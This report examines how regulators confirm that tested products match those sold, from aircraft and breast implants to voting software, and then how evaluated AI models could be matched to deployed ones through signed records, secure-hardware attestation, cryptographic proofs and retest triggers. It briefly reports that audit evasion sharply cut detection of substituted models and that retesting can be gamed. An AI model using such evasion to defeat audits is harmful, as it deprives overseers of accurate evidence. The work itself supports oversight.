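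Finally, a provider that expects an audit may try to evade it. Lu and colleagues tested several forms of evasion and still caught most substitutes. But one form reduced the detection rates for two slightly altered versions of Qwen3.5-27B to 15% and 10%. Without evasion, the same detection method had caught both every time.

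## Controls used for physical goods and regulated software

Authorities that approve cars, aircraft, medical implants and voting machines have several ways to check that a test result applies to the product people use. An inspector can compare the test version with the product before the test, in the factory or after the product reaches customers. The usefulness of the comparison depends first on who picks the item to compare.

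### Who picks the specimen

Suppose a share $p$ of the units on sale differ from the approved design, and an inspector takes $n$ of them at random. Each unit matches the design with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ match with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of getting at least one unit that differs is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Share of sold units that differ | Chance that 3 random units include one | Units needed for a 90% chance |
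|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 88% | 4 |
| 10% | 27% | 22 |
| 1% | 3% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,302 |

If every sold unit differs from the tested one, as with Daihatsu's cut door linings, an inspector can find the difference by checking a single unit from a showroom. The inspector needs something to compare it with, such as the tested specimen or a detailed record of it, and a test report that gives only the product's name is not enough.

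The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every different unit in the sample. If the inspector notices only half of them, 22 units give a 68% chance of a discovery when $p$ is 0.1, and reaching 90% takes 45 units. The units must also be independent of each other. Factories work in batches, so an inspector may learn little more from 22 boards from one pallet than from one board. It is better to spread the sample over several shops and production dates.

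None of this applies if the manufacturer chooses the specimen. Even if 99% of units differ, a manufacturer that knows which ones can submit one of the other 1%.

### Inspecting the test article before the test

Aviation authorities deal with special samples by inspecting the test article first. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't normally accept an aircraft or part for an official test until the applicant has shown that it matches the design. *Inspection and tests*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires the materials to match the specifications, the parts to match the drawings, and the manufacturing and assembly to follow the processes in the design. Nobody may then change the article before presenting it for the test, unless the FAA allows it. The applicant must also give the FAA a written statement of conformity for each aircraft or part it presents,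 under a rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statement of conformity*.

The FAA can send its own inspector as well. According to the FAA's *Requesting Conformity Inspections*, the engineering office in charge of the project sends a request to the local manufacturing inspection office, with any instructions critical to the inspection. An inspector, or a private person the FAA has authorised to act for it, then examines the article. The inspection can also cover the part's installation, the test rig and the calibration of the instruments.

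If the test article does not match the drawings, an authorised engineer decides what to do and may approve a corrected drawing. This is legitimate if the factory then builds to the new drawing. Otherwise, the test article matches its drawing but still differs from the product the factory makes.

A conformity inspection would have had a good chance of stopping Daihatsu's special samples. An inspector could have compared the car with its design and found that the timer that fired the airbag was not part of it. The cuts in the door linings were on the back, so the inspector would have had to look behind the panel. The inspection also has to take place shortly before the test, or someone has to guard or seal the article in between, because the ban on later changes does not by itself prevent them.

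The industry has complained about the duplication. ARAC, a committee that advises the FAA on its rules, argues that the FAA's own check needlessly repeats the applicant's, and says that the European and Canadian authorities do not require a second one. The second check adds little except delay unless the applicant's was careless or false, so judging its value requires knowing how often FAA inspectors find something the applicant missed. The FAA's check is also less independent when the person doing it works for the manufacturer, as some FAA designees do.

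Inspecting the test article, however thoroughly, does not show whether later units will match it. The FAA normally relies on the manufacturer's own approved production system to ensure that they do. If a manufacturer has no production certificate, an FAA representative must inspect every new aircraft for workmanship, materials and conformity with the approved data, and check how it flies, according to the certification procedures in FAA (2005). Inspecting every unit removes the sampling problem, but is practical only for expensive products made in small numbers.

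### Reference samples and chemical fingerprints

For a material such as foam or plastic, a certifier can keep part of the tested specimen and compare later production with it. Similarly, medicine makers in the European Union must keep samples of every finished batch for at least a year after its expiry date, so that an investigator can examine the samples if a patient or pharmacist reports a problem.

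A chemical fingerprint makes the comparison quicker. The laboratory measures properties that depend on the recipe, stores the results with the certificate, and repeats the measurements on samples from the factory or a shop. UL, a large American certifier, uses three measurements for plastics. Infrared spectroscopy records which wavelengths the material absorbs, which depends on its chemical bonds. Thermogravimetric analysis records how its weight falls as it heats up and decomposes. Differential scanning calorimetry records the heat it absorbs or releases, which shows the temperature at which it melts. All three need only a small piece of material and cost far less than a fire test on a wall.

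A test can distinguish two versions of a product only if it measures a property that differs between them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the core of Arconic's older panel was linear low-density polyethylene and the core of its successor was ordinary low-density polyethylene. After the fire, the British government offered to test small pieces of panels cut from other buildings by measuring the heat that the core released when burned. This test works well for distinguishing polyethylene from a mineral-filled fire-retardant core, but the two kinds of polyethylene release almost the same amount of heat. Their melting points usually differ by about ten degrees, so calorimetry that measured melting could have told them apart.

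Batches vary a little even when the manufacturer hasn't changed the recipe, so the certifier has to measure several to learn how much variation is normal. A manufacturer can change the recipe without being noticed if the fingerprint stays within that range. A difference in the fingerprint means that the old fire test no longer covers the material, unless someone can explain why the difference is harmless. It doesn't show that the new material is worse.

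A chemical fingerprint also does not record shape. The riveted and folded forms of Arconic's newer panel had the same chemistry but gave very different results in the fire test. Someone had to compare the panel on the building with the specimen in the laboratory to catch the difference in form.

### Factory audits and the PIP breast implants

In a factory audit, the certifier visits the plant, reads the production records and compares what it finds with the approved process. This can expose a change in ingredients that a customer would never notice. Audits failed to expose one at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled most of its breast implants with an unapproved gel made from industrial silicone.

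The Court of Justice of the European Union described the certifier's role in a 2017 judgment, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff used the advance notice to hide the unapproved gel and related paperwork, and French government inspectors discovered the fraud only in March 2010. A British expert group reported in 2012 that PIP's implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other implants, though it found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

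The court held that EU law at the time did not impose a general duty on certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. Certifiers had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The European Commission had already recommended, in September 2013, that certifiers of medical devices make an unannounced audit at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years, and requires the certifier to test a sample of devices from current production or the manufacturing process.

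Unannounced audits make it harder to hide drums of gel, but five years can pass between them, and a company could keep the evidence at another site. Under the 2013 recommendation, auditors should also compare the quantity of approved raw material that the manufacturer bought or made with the number of finished products. This comparison can reveal a substitution even if auditors never see it happen. A company that bought enough approved gel for only a quarter of its implants would have to explain what was in the rest. It could forge the invoices, but the auditor can check the purchases with the supplier.

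Testing the implants would also have revealed the wrong gel. Chemists who later analysed PIP's gel found higher levels of certain small silicone molecules than in other manufacturers' implants. Since most of PIP's implants contained the wrong gel, the sampling formula suggests that a small sample taken from hospitals would almost certainly have included at least one of them.

### Reporting changes, and the Boeing 737 MAX

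Certifiers usually also require manufacturers to report planned changes. The certifier decides whether the old test results still apply, and if they don't, the manufacturer repeats the relevant tests before selling the new version. The weakness is that the evidence comes from the manufacturer. Kingspan, for example, never reported its change to K15. Certifiers therefore need audits or samples to check whether the reports are complete.

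Reporting can also fail when a company tells some people at the authority about a change but not others. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The early design limited each movement to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS operate at lower speeds.

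In *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020), the US Department of Transportation's inspector general examined what the FAA knew about a change to MCAS, a flight-control function. Boeing did not submit certification documents that described the change, which it had judged did not make MCAS more hazardous. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved the pilots' training told the inspector general that they did not. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two aircraft after receiving false readings from a sensor, and 346 people died in the crashes.

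The safety assessment that FAA engineers had seen described an earlier design with a weaker MCAS. Inspecting the test aircraft would not necessarily have revealed this, because an aircraft with the stronger MCAS matched the final design. To prevent such a gap, each assessment has to identify the version of the design it covers, and a change to the design has to trigger a review of every assessment that depends on the changed part. Reviewers also need to see the change itself, since a manufacturer's summary may not show why it matters.

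### Retesting products from the market

In market surveillance, an authority obtains and tests a product that is already on sale or in use. This can reveal that the sample submitted for certification was specially prepared, that the recipe changed later or that the workmanship was poor. The authority does not need to know in advance which problem to look for.

A 2018 European Union regulation made such tests compulsory for vehicles. Each country's surveillance authority must carry out at least one test a year for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered the previous year, with a minimum of five. The authority considers risk and complaints when choosing what to test, and it can demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms.

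The European Commission also runs its own tests. It can select production vehicles, which the manufacturer must supply for fair compensation, or borrow registered vehicles from owners who agree. If it hires a testing organisation, it must not use the one that did the original approval test. The manufacturer must hand over all the settings needed to reproduce the conditions of the approval test. Otherwise, it could blame any failure on a difference in the method.

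The programmes are small. The French authority had 11 staff and a budget of €4.5 million in 2024, according to SSMVM's *Rapport d'activité 2024*. It rented or bought vehicles, put them under seal and sent them to outside laboratories. It completed 58 tests on 24 vehicles and two separately approved parts, just above its legal minimum of 55. Another 154 tests were under way or planned. It blamed the low number of completed tests on a delay in renewing its contracts.

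| Programme | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2024 | 24 vehicles and two parts, for safety and emissions | Some older models exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides; two vehicles failed driver-assistance tests |
| Sweden, 2025 | 79 cars in use, for emissions | 77 passed, 2 failed |
| European Commission, 2023 | Cars and other vehicles, for emissions | No failures in standard laboratory and road tests; one durability failure |

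These figures do not measure how often sold vehicles differ from tested ones. The Swedish authority selected groups of similar cars partly by their warranty claims, sales and number of configurations on offer (Lindell, 2026, *In-Service Conformity Report 2025*). It usually tested three cars from each group. Because the sample was chosen partly for risk, it cannot give the failure rate of all cars. One of the two failures was also an extreme outlier that the authority was still investigating. The cars had typically covered more than 15,000 kilometres, and a car that left the factory exactly as approved can fail later because a part has worn out. A car can also pass an emissions test despite differing from the approved version, for example in its door linings.

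After discussions with manufacturers, the French authority concluded that they had prepared the approval vehicles very carefully, for instance by charging the battery and getting the exhaust-treatment system into the best state. Its own tests did not reproduce these ideal conditions, which it offered as an explanation for why some cars modestly exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit. All the cars that failed used the same type of exhaust technology, a trap that stores nitrogen oxides. If the authority's explanation is right, the approved and sold cars could have had identical parts. Careful preparation still improves a car's test results, and whether a car prepared this way counts as a special sample depends on how much preparation the test rules allow.

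Some high emissions did not break the rules. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024), which reports the Commission's tests, attributes them to control strategies that national authorities had checked and approved in principle, such as adding extra fuel to protect a hot engine.

The French authority looks for defeat devices by running a test close to the official one but with a condition changed, such as the temperature. If a small change makes emissions jump, software may be detecting the official test. A jump could also have an innocent technical cause, so the authority treats it as grounds for investigation. In 2024 it ran 20 such tests. Ten were on recent models and showed nothing unusual. The other ten followed up earlier suspicions about older models whose emission controls work much less well at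 some temperatures, and the authority decided to have an outside body analyse the engine software as well.

When a retest finds a problem, the authority has to decide how far it extends. In one French case, the manufacturer had to bring the tested vehicle into compliance, but after its investigation the correction was not extended to the rest of the model family. Under the EU's rules for the carbon dioxide figures of heavy vehicles, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, the authority instead tests vehicles one after another until the results are clear enough to pass or fail the whole family. If the family fails, the official figures for all the vehicles concerned should be corrected, which makes the certificate match the product, although buyers have already paid for the better figures.

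From 5 July 2026, the 2018 regulation, in its 2024 version, also requires EU countries to let the public look up a vehicle's certificate of conformity by vehicle identification number. An owner can then see which approved design the manufacturer claims the car follows, and a tester who has the car can check that claim.

### Voting machines and approved software versions

Because software can be copied exactly, an authority can require the deployed version to match the certified one exactly. For voting systems certified by the US Election Assistance Commission, a laboratory first reviews the source code. It then compiles the program under controlled conditions, calculates a hash of each file, and deposits the result. Election officials can later calculate the hashes of the files on their own machines and compare them with the laboratory's. If even one character of a file has changed, its hash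 will almost certainly be different.

A matching hash is much stronger evidence of sameness than any fingerprint of a foam, but it covers only the files that someone hashes. Settings, ballot layouts and hardware may still differ. If a voting machine reports its own hash, altered software could return the expected value, so officials need to read the files with an independent tool.

California had no routine checks in 2003, when state officials reviewing an upgrade of Diebold's touchscreen voting software learned from company employees that it was already in use (Hoffman and Reiterman, 2003, *Secretary of State Orders Audit of All Counties' Voting Systems*). At least one county had used unapproved software in that October's vote on recalling the governor. The state's chief election officer, Kevin Shelley, ordered an audit of all 58 counties.

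The first results came in December. Farber (2003), in *Report on the use of uncertified software in California voting machines*, circulated an attendee's account of the state certification panel's meeting. According to the account, auditors had found uncertified software or firmware in all 17 counties that used Diebold equipment.

Unlike the results for cars, this is a direct count of version mismatches, and it has no sampling error because the auditors covered every Diebold county. The auditors counted a county if it used any uncertified version, so the figure does not give the share of machines affected. It also does not show that any votes were miscounted, since a version can be uncertified either because it contains something dangerous or because nobody submitted the paperwork for a small correction.

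Shelley later asked California's attorney general to open a criminal and civil investigation of Diebold, the Los Angeles Times' *State Blocks Digital Voting* reported. The company had apologised for using unapproved software in Alameda County, but it disputed his accusations and said it had been open with state and local officials. The rule that counties should use only approved versions had not prevented the breach, and the state learned of it only because employees mentioned it.

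### Gambling machines and measuring instruments

Casino regulators check software more routinely because players and casinos both have a motive to alter it. Under widely used technical standards, a slot machine must verify its own critical programs and stop play if the check fails. It must also let an inspector verify them with an outside device, since a modified machine might skip its own check.

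Inspectors can tamper with the products they check. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gambling regulator whose job was to find flaws in slot machine software, secretly modified machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. A hash comparison is only as trustworthy as the people who hold the reference hashes and the checking equipment. This kind of fraud is harder when two organisations keep separate copies of the reference hashes.

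Fuel pumps, electricity meters and shop scales also run on software, and a small change to it could cheat thousands of customers out of a little money each. The EU's 2014 directive on measuring instruments requires that an instrument's software be easy to identify and that evidence of any intervention be kept for a reasonable time. An inspector can read a version number or checksum from the display and compare it with the certificate. Because the software produces what the display shows, this is weaker evidence than a hash calculated from outside the instrument, and physical seals and event logs have to support it.

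European guidance on measuring instruments lets a manufacturer separate the software that affects the measurement from the rest. The manufacturer can then change the colour of a menu, for example, without changing the approved part. For this to be safe, the laboratory has to confirm that the unapproved part can't influence the measurement.

### Security patches that break the match

Exact matching has a drawback when the approved version turns out to be faulty. A repair changes the file, so the repaired version fails the hash check just as a sabotaged one would.

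NIST and its Canadian counterpart validate cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and manage keys, against a security standard. Each certificate lists the version of the module and the operating environments that the laboratory tested. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information. When a manufacturer patches a vulnerability in a module, the patched version is not on the certificate until the validation programme accepts it. Until then, a customer who needs a certified version has to run the one with the known vulnerability.

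Californian counties had a similar choice with GEMS, the program that counted votes on Diebold's systems. Version 1.18.19 had a flaw that could delete votes without warning. The company, by then called Premier, had emailed counties a workaround that staff had to carry out as soon as they started the program. But the chief election officer of Humboldt County, who took the job in 2007, had not seen the email, according to Route Fifty's *Flaw in vote-tallying software silently deletes votes* (2009). Premier's spokesman said that the company had also discussed the flaw with customers many times and repeatedly urged them to move to a corrected release, but that three counties had declined and got the state's permission to keep using the old one.

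The spokesman gave no reason for the counties' decision, so it may have had nothing to do with certification. The case still shows a limit of version checks, because the hash of GEMS 1.18.19 could have matched that of the approved file even though the program lost votes.

Some regulators have relaxed the requirement that the deployed version match the tested one. The cryptographic programme offers a shorter review for changes that only fix a publicly listed vulnerability. The Election Assistance Commission can accept a minor software change without full testing if a laboratory has reviewed it and agrees that it is minor. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for the US government, adopted a policy in 2025 that allows patched versions of validated modules, because it considers leaving a known vulnerability unpatched the greater risk.

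All three depend on somebody judging correctly that a change is small. Boeing's engineers thought their change to MCAS left the hazard the same. It is safer if the manufacturer doesn't make that judgement alone. It is also safer if a patch released before its review gets its own entry on the certificate, with its hash, the reason for the exception and a deadline for laboratory testing. Customers could then install the patch at once and still see that the original tests covered an earlier version.

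## Controls for evaluated and deployed AI systems

Certificates for voting machines and encryption modules identify the approved software by version or hash, so that someone can compare it with the software in use. An evaluator could publish a similar record for an AI service, but it would have to cover much more than one set of files.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a simple record for a public agency that uses an AI model to help assess grant applications. The agency signs a public list of hashes that identify the approved model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs the model. A commercial AI service's record needs more fields because the service also has safeguards, tools and routing rules.

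### The fields of an evaluation record

| Field | What the record contains | Difference it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and precision | A hash of the model files at each precision served | Another checkpoint, variant or quantized copy |
| Serving software | Its version and hash, and the types of chip it runs on | A fault or shortcut that changes the answers |
| System prompt | A hash, with the full text available to auditors | Instructions that were absent from the test |
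| Safeguards | A hash of each classifier and its settings, and whether it was on | Filters switched off for the test or changed later |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning level, length limit, number of attempts | More computing power than customers get |
| Tools | Search, code execution and other software around the model | A stronger harness than customers have |
| Routing rules | Which model answers which requests, and each model's share of the test answers | Answers from a fallback model |
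| Test | Evaluator, dates, set of questions and results | A result that predates the current version |
| Permitted changes | Changes that leave the result valid, with the evidence for each | An update that nobody has tested |
| Expiry | An end date, and events that end the record sooner | An old result presented as current |

A quantized copy of a model has a different hash from the original, even if the two behave almost identically. The record therefore needs a hash for each precision, and the evaluator needs evidence that the result applies to each. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents a procedure in which secure hardware quantizes a model and certifies that the new files came from the original. This certification proves where the copy came from, but not that it performs as well. In the paper's tests, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit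 version scored 58.9%, though their input length limits also differed.

Some fields contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The provider can publish only a hash of these fields and show the contents to an auditor, who recalculates the hash. Short entries, such as a temperature setting, need extra protection because anyone could hash every plausible value and see which one matches. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it.

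A system card may need several records, because results with the filters on and results with the filters off come from different configurations, even if the weights are the same.

Permitted changes need to be worded precisely enough for an auditor to check, such as "temperature between 0.5 and 1, tested at both ends". An entry such as "minor improvements" would allow almost anything. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that every certification state the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it depends on, and what would count as a material change. After such a change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it.

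### What a signature on the record proves

The developer and the evaluator would each sign the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that the holder of the private key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its tool for signing model files.

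A signature doesn't prove that the contents are true or that the provider is running the listed files. If Daihatsu's staff had signed their test reports this way, the report with the false impact speed for the Copen would still have had a valid signature.

A dishonest signer can also put any date on a record. Submitting the record to a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones, prevents this. In the grant-scoring design, the agency logs its list when it adopts its policy, so it cannot later redefine the approved configuration to match whatever it ran.

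Separate signatures from the developer and the evaluator would show which claims each vouches for. A developer can vouch for the weights on its servers, but an evaluator that only sent prompts can vouch for no more than its questions, dates and results. For example, METR could have signed its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the claim that OpenAI had given it the final checkpoint.

### Giving auditors access to the deployment systems

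An auditor with access to the provider's servers can compare them directly with the record. The auditor would pick servers at random, calculate the hashes with independent software, and read the current system prompt, classifier settings and routing rules. The auditor needs to take away only the results, not a copy of the weights. The check covers only the time of the visit, though, and a provider that knew the date could switch back to the approved version, much as PIP hid its unapproved gel.

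Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Length | Does the auditor check that the tested system is the deployed one? | Cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
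| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | No, the auditor relies heavily on the company's word | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Yes, with some continuous monitoring | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Yes, with full access and much more monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Yes, with hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

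Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Some of these researchers work for organisations that carry out evaluations or audits and could benefit if developers adopted the scheme. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol seems closer to AAL-1, because METR had to take OpenAI's word for which checkpoint it received.

At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the developer's own tests, read internal records and interview staff. They would also develop statistical signatures of the audited models to check that the deployed models match. Unlike an outsider, an auditor inside the company can use the audited model as the reference. The auditor should still compare the model files where possible, since tests of a model's answers can miss small changes to its weights.

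AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors. It should therefore catch a careless mix-up between versions, but it could miss a deception as well prepared as the one at Celotex, where staff disguised the extra boards in the test wall.

### Attestation by secure hardware

With attestation, a customer's software could check every answer without an auditor visiting. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read or alter. The chip calculates hashes of the software and weights inside the environment and signs them with a key that nobody can extract. The customer's software then compares the signed hashes with the record of the tested version.

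In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the developer loads an encrypted model into the secure environment, and the auditor loads encrypted questions and scoring code. The hardware runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, questions and code to the result. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

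When the model is deployed, the hardware runs it only if its hash matches the tested one. For each answer, the hardware then signs a statement linking the model, prompt, answer and test result. This would catch a developer that deployed the wrong file, whether by accident or deliberately.

The prototype was expensive, mainly because it ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) normally used for AI. Running the model on ordinary processors cost 21.7 times as much as on a GPU, and the secure environment multiplied that by another 2.2. Together they raised the price of 100,000 tokens about 48-fold, from $0.12 to $5.80. Schnabl and colleagues thought that secure GPUs could bring the overhead down to about five times.

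Cai and colleagues measured a much smaller overhead on a single secure GPU running Llama 3 8B. Output speed fell modestly, and the wait for the first token grew by 9% with one request at a time and 16% with 64. These results suggest that attestation is practical for small models. It is less clear whether it is practical for the largest ones, which need many GPUs working together. Schnabl and colleagues said secure GPUs did not support this in 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations inside secure GPUs, but only on small systems that were not in production.

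Customers also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. A developer could run the same audit on hardware from several makers and let customers choose which to trust. But this would put the weights and questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any one product could leak them.

Attestation covers only what the hardware measures. If a classifier or router runs on another machine, the signed hashes give no information about it. Cai and colleagues add that customers need to be able to inspect the serving software, since they can't learn what secret code does from its hash.

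### Cryptographic proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust a hardware maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a hash, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof with each answer, which lets the customer check that the committed weights produced that answer from the prompt. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow and expensive.

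*DiFR* (2025) reports that one system needed 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. Another system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for each pass through Llama 2 13B, which needs roughly one pass per token. Proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would therefore take about 18 days, longer than any customer would wait. *DiFR* adds another 23 days for generating commitments, though this may be too high if the provider can reuse its commitment to the weights.

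*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM on Llama 2 7B and proposes a much faster method. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in the calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through the network. The customer can check these in about 12 milliseconds, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

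The method is fast because the customer checks only a tiny part of the calculation. A single check would probably miss a provider that altered a few steps, but it would be more likely to catch one that ran a completely different model, because most of that model's intermediate values would be inconsistent with the committed weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training instead of individual answers. The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. A developer could use it to support a claim about a finished model, but it wouldn't show which model had answered a particular customer.

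All these proofs cover only the calculation specified in advance. If the specification includes the weights but not the filter, the provider can change the filter and every proof will still be valid. For large commercial services, attestation looks much closer to practical use than these proofs do.

### Changes that should lead to a retest

Providers update their services so often that a record would soon be useless if every change cancelled it. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences.

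A capability trigger applies when a change shifts benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly alters how often the model refuses a fixed set of safety questions, or gives the model a new dangerous ability. The provider then has to repeat the full evaluation. A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, whatever the cause, and the provider then has to update its documentation. A component trigger applies when the provider changes a component such as a system prompt, classifier, routing rule, tool or computing budget. The provider then has to disclose the change within a fixed period.

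A drift trigger might have exposed the bugs that affected Claude in August 2025 if the monitoring prompts had reached the faulty servers. A component trigger would have covered the new classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026. But disclosing that kind of change doesn't seem to be enough, because a new classifier can invalidate an earlier finding that the safeguards resist jailbreaks. The provider should also retest the safeguards.

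The capability trigger has a practical difficulty, since a provider can't know whether a change has shifted the scores until it has tested the new version. It therefore needs a cheap screening test for every change, with the full evaluation reserved for changes that exceed the limit. The screening test also has to be large enough. If a share $p_1$ of harmful requests succeeded before the update and $p_2$ succeed after it, the number of prompts needed for each version is about

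$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 limit false alarms to 5% and give an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, the provider would need about 1,140 prompts. With only 200, it would detect that rise about one time in five.

Nobody has settled how large a change must be to count. Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative, and Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification.

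### Change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical AI get some changes authorised in advance. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

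For example, the maker of software that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker would promise to release the new version only if it still found a stated share of fractures in a reserved set of images. The maker could not use the plan to add tumour detection.

The permitted-changes field could work the same way, with a test and a pass mark for each kind of change. This would be harder for a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes than for a device with one medical task. The FDA's approach also relies on manufacturers to run the later tests honestly, so an AI certifier that copied it would still need audits.

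### The cost of retesting and the risk of tuning to the test

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that assurance about a model goes out of date faster than assurance about a company's systems or governance. It also costs the most and delays releases the most. DeepSeek made ten releases under the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months. At Brundage and colleagues' estimated prices, an AAL-1 audit of each would have cost $3 million to $6 million, and each would have taken several weeks of the roughly two months between releases. A large developer could probably bear that for its main model, but not for every change to a prompt or filter.

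Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Automated tools would monitor the programming interface and configuration continuously, new releases would trigger reviews, and auditors would examine governance once or twice a year. The provider could install urgent safety fixes immediately, as with security patches, and mark the affected results as untested.

If the retest always uses the same questions, a provider can adjust the model until it passes without making it any safer on other prompts. This can happen unintentionally, because a team that keeps the updates that pass and drops the ones that fail gradually tunes the model to the test.

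Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set, though they accept that neither would solve the problem completely. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes it difficult to compare scores over time. An evaluator can avoid this by testing both the old and new versions of the system on the new questions, but only if the provider keeps the old version available.

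Outsiders would also need permission to run these tests, because many providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of use. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. Conditions for this protection could include open methods, a non-commercial purpose and notice to the provider.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require new paperwork after some changes, but none seems to require proof that the evaluated and deployed systems match.

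| Law or code | Change that requires a new assessment or report | Status | Proof of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "substantial modification" | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None expressly required |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | One that materially undermines the safety report | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | A "substantially modified version" of a frontier model | In force since January 2026 | Not required |
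| New York's RAISE Act | A "substantially modified version" of a frontier model | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A "new or substantially modified" frontier model | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | None expressly required, but auditors could check |

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. A substantial modification is a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose. For most stand-alone systems, the provider carries out the new assessment itself. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications, which resembles the FDA's approach.

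These rules are not yet in force for high-risk systems. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

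Developers that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI agree to update their safety reports when they have reason to think that a change has materially undermined the case for accepting a model's risks. Further training or access to new tools could have this effect. Under separate European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adding a new system prompt or filter takes almost no training, so it would fall below this threshold.

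California's SB 53 covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators, but they do not have to name the version tested.

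Large developers decide for themselves when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", and must explain how they decide. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can supply an early checkpoint without first publishing a report. This exemption is sensible, but the law does not require the later report to disclose that the checkpoint differed from the released model.

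SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that knowingly presented biology results from an old checkpoint as the deployed model's results might break this rule. The rule would not cover Meta's leaderboard score, because it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

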